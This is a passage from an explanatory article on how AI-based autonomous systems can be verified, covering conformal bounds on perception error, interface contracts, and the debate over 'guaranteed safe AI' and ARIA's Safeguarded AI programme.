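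The 99 per cent is also an average over all images. If one image in a hundred shows an obstacle closer than 5 metres, the network's error could exceed the bound on every such image. An engineer can reduce this problem by computing a separate bound for each range of distances. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) and *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) develop bounds that depend on the state in this way, for use in proofs about the whole system.

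In a closed loop, the bound must hold repeatedly. A camera that takes 20 images a second takes 100 in five seconds. If the error for each image has a 1 per cent chance of exceeding the bound, the chance that at least one does can be as high as 100 per cent, so nothing is guaranteed for the five seconds as a whole. To be 99 per cent sure about all 100 images, the engineer can require 99.99 per cent for each, which takes at least 9,999 calibration images. Alternatively, the engineer can record the largest error in each of 99 complete test drives and use the largest of these errors as the bound. A new drive then stays within the bound with a probability of at least 99 per cent, provided that it is exchangeable with the 99 test drives.

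A failure in one drive out of a hundred would be unacceptable for a car. Demonstrating a much lower failure rate requires correspondingly more test drives, and it is difficult to collect enough evidence that way.

### Verifying interfaces and small parts

Cars and robots increasingly use foundation models, but Zheng and colleagues argue against trying to prove such a model correct as a whole. Its size and randomness make a proof difficult, and because its tasks are open-ended, there is no complete statement of what "correct" would mean. The properties that matter for safety usually depend on how perception, planning and physical motion interact, so a theorem about the model alone wouldn't establish them.

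One proposal is to verify the parts of a system that have a clear specification. These include the rules that check a planned action, the software that plans from a list of objects, and translations between formats. An interface can also have a contract, in the style of assume-guarantee reasoning. For example, a perception component might guarantee a limit on its position error in daylight with a clean lens. If those conditions don't hold, the component has to report "unknown" instead of its best guess. Conformal bounds can provide the numbers in such a contract, as long as the contract records the assumptions about the data that the bounds depend on.

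The translation from a network's output to a list of objects needs particular care because it can discard the network's uncertainty. If a network gives a 60 per cent probability that a landing site is clear, and the next program stores this as "clear", every later step may be logically correct and still lead to a crash. A verifier can check that the translation preserves the probability, but not whether the probability was accurate.

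Contracts could also reduce the work of updating a system. If engineers replace the perception model and show that the new one meets the same contract, they need new evidence about perception but don't have to repeat the proof about the planner. Zheng and colleagues recognise that most of the requirements don't yet exist in a usable form. A phrase such as "select a safe landing site" is precise only when someone specifies the slope, the distance from people, the wind and the acceptable uncertainty.

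### Guaranteed safe AI

Other researchers want to extend proofs to general-purpose AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose authors include Sanjit Seshia and Clark Barrett. Their approach has three components:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- A **safety specification** describes which effects are acceptable.
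- A **verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

This is the usual arrangement for verification, applied to a much larger environment. The guarantee can be probabilistic. For example, an AI system might propose a schedule for a power grid with a proof that, according to the world model, the chance of a blackout is below one in a million. The operators would use only schedules with such a proof, so nobody would have to verify the AI system itself. In this respect the scheme resembles Simplex, but the world model has to cover every effect that the specification mentions.

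Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, and that the most serious threats from AI involve parts of the world that nobody can model well enough. A proof that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for instance, would need a model of its effects in the human body. Even a perfect model would need measurements of the starting conditions, and these measurements are often unavailable. Dickson also doubts that AI will improve such models soon enough to help.

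Supporters of these methods can reply that the guarantee was always relative to the world model, as it is for bridges and aircraft, and that the model can be conservative instead of exact. Robust control does this by proving stability for every system in an uncertainty set. Similarly, a DNA synthesiser could refuse every sequence that isn't on an approved list. Engineers could then prove, without modelling the human body, that its software enforces the list.

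This reply works where a simple, cautious rule leaves the system useful. The approved list would also block most new medicines, and someone would still have to decide what belongs on it. Many of the harms that worry people most, such as persuading someone to do something dangerous, have no obvious rule of this kind. The disagreement is therefore about how many important uses of AI have a model cautious enough to trust that still permits useful work.

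The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) took up the approach in 2024 with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple. ARIA planned to use advanced AI to help experts build mathematical models of particular domains, such as energy networks, and to check AI-generated solutions against those models. Modelling one domain is a narrower task than modelling everything a general-purpose system might do.

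AI-written proofs for 123 software libraries have since strengthened one part of the supporters' case. They suggest that producing a long proof no longer has to be a serious obstacle, at least for software. But those proofs relied on an almost exact model of a processor and established a simple property, that the program doesn't crash. They don't answer Dickson's objection, which is about modelling and measuring the physical world. AI might also help to write world models, but people would still have to test them against the world.

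In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues still described full verification of general-purpose models as "technically remote". They considered it a worthwhile long-term goal but thought such models could be used without it if engineers could establish the safety of the surrounding system in other ways.
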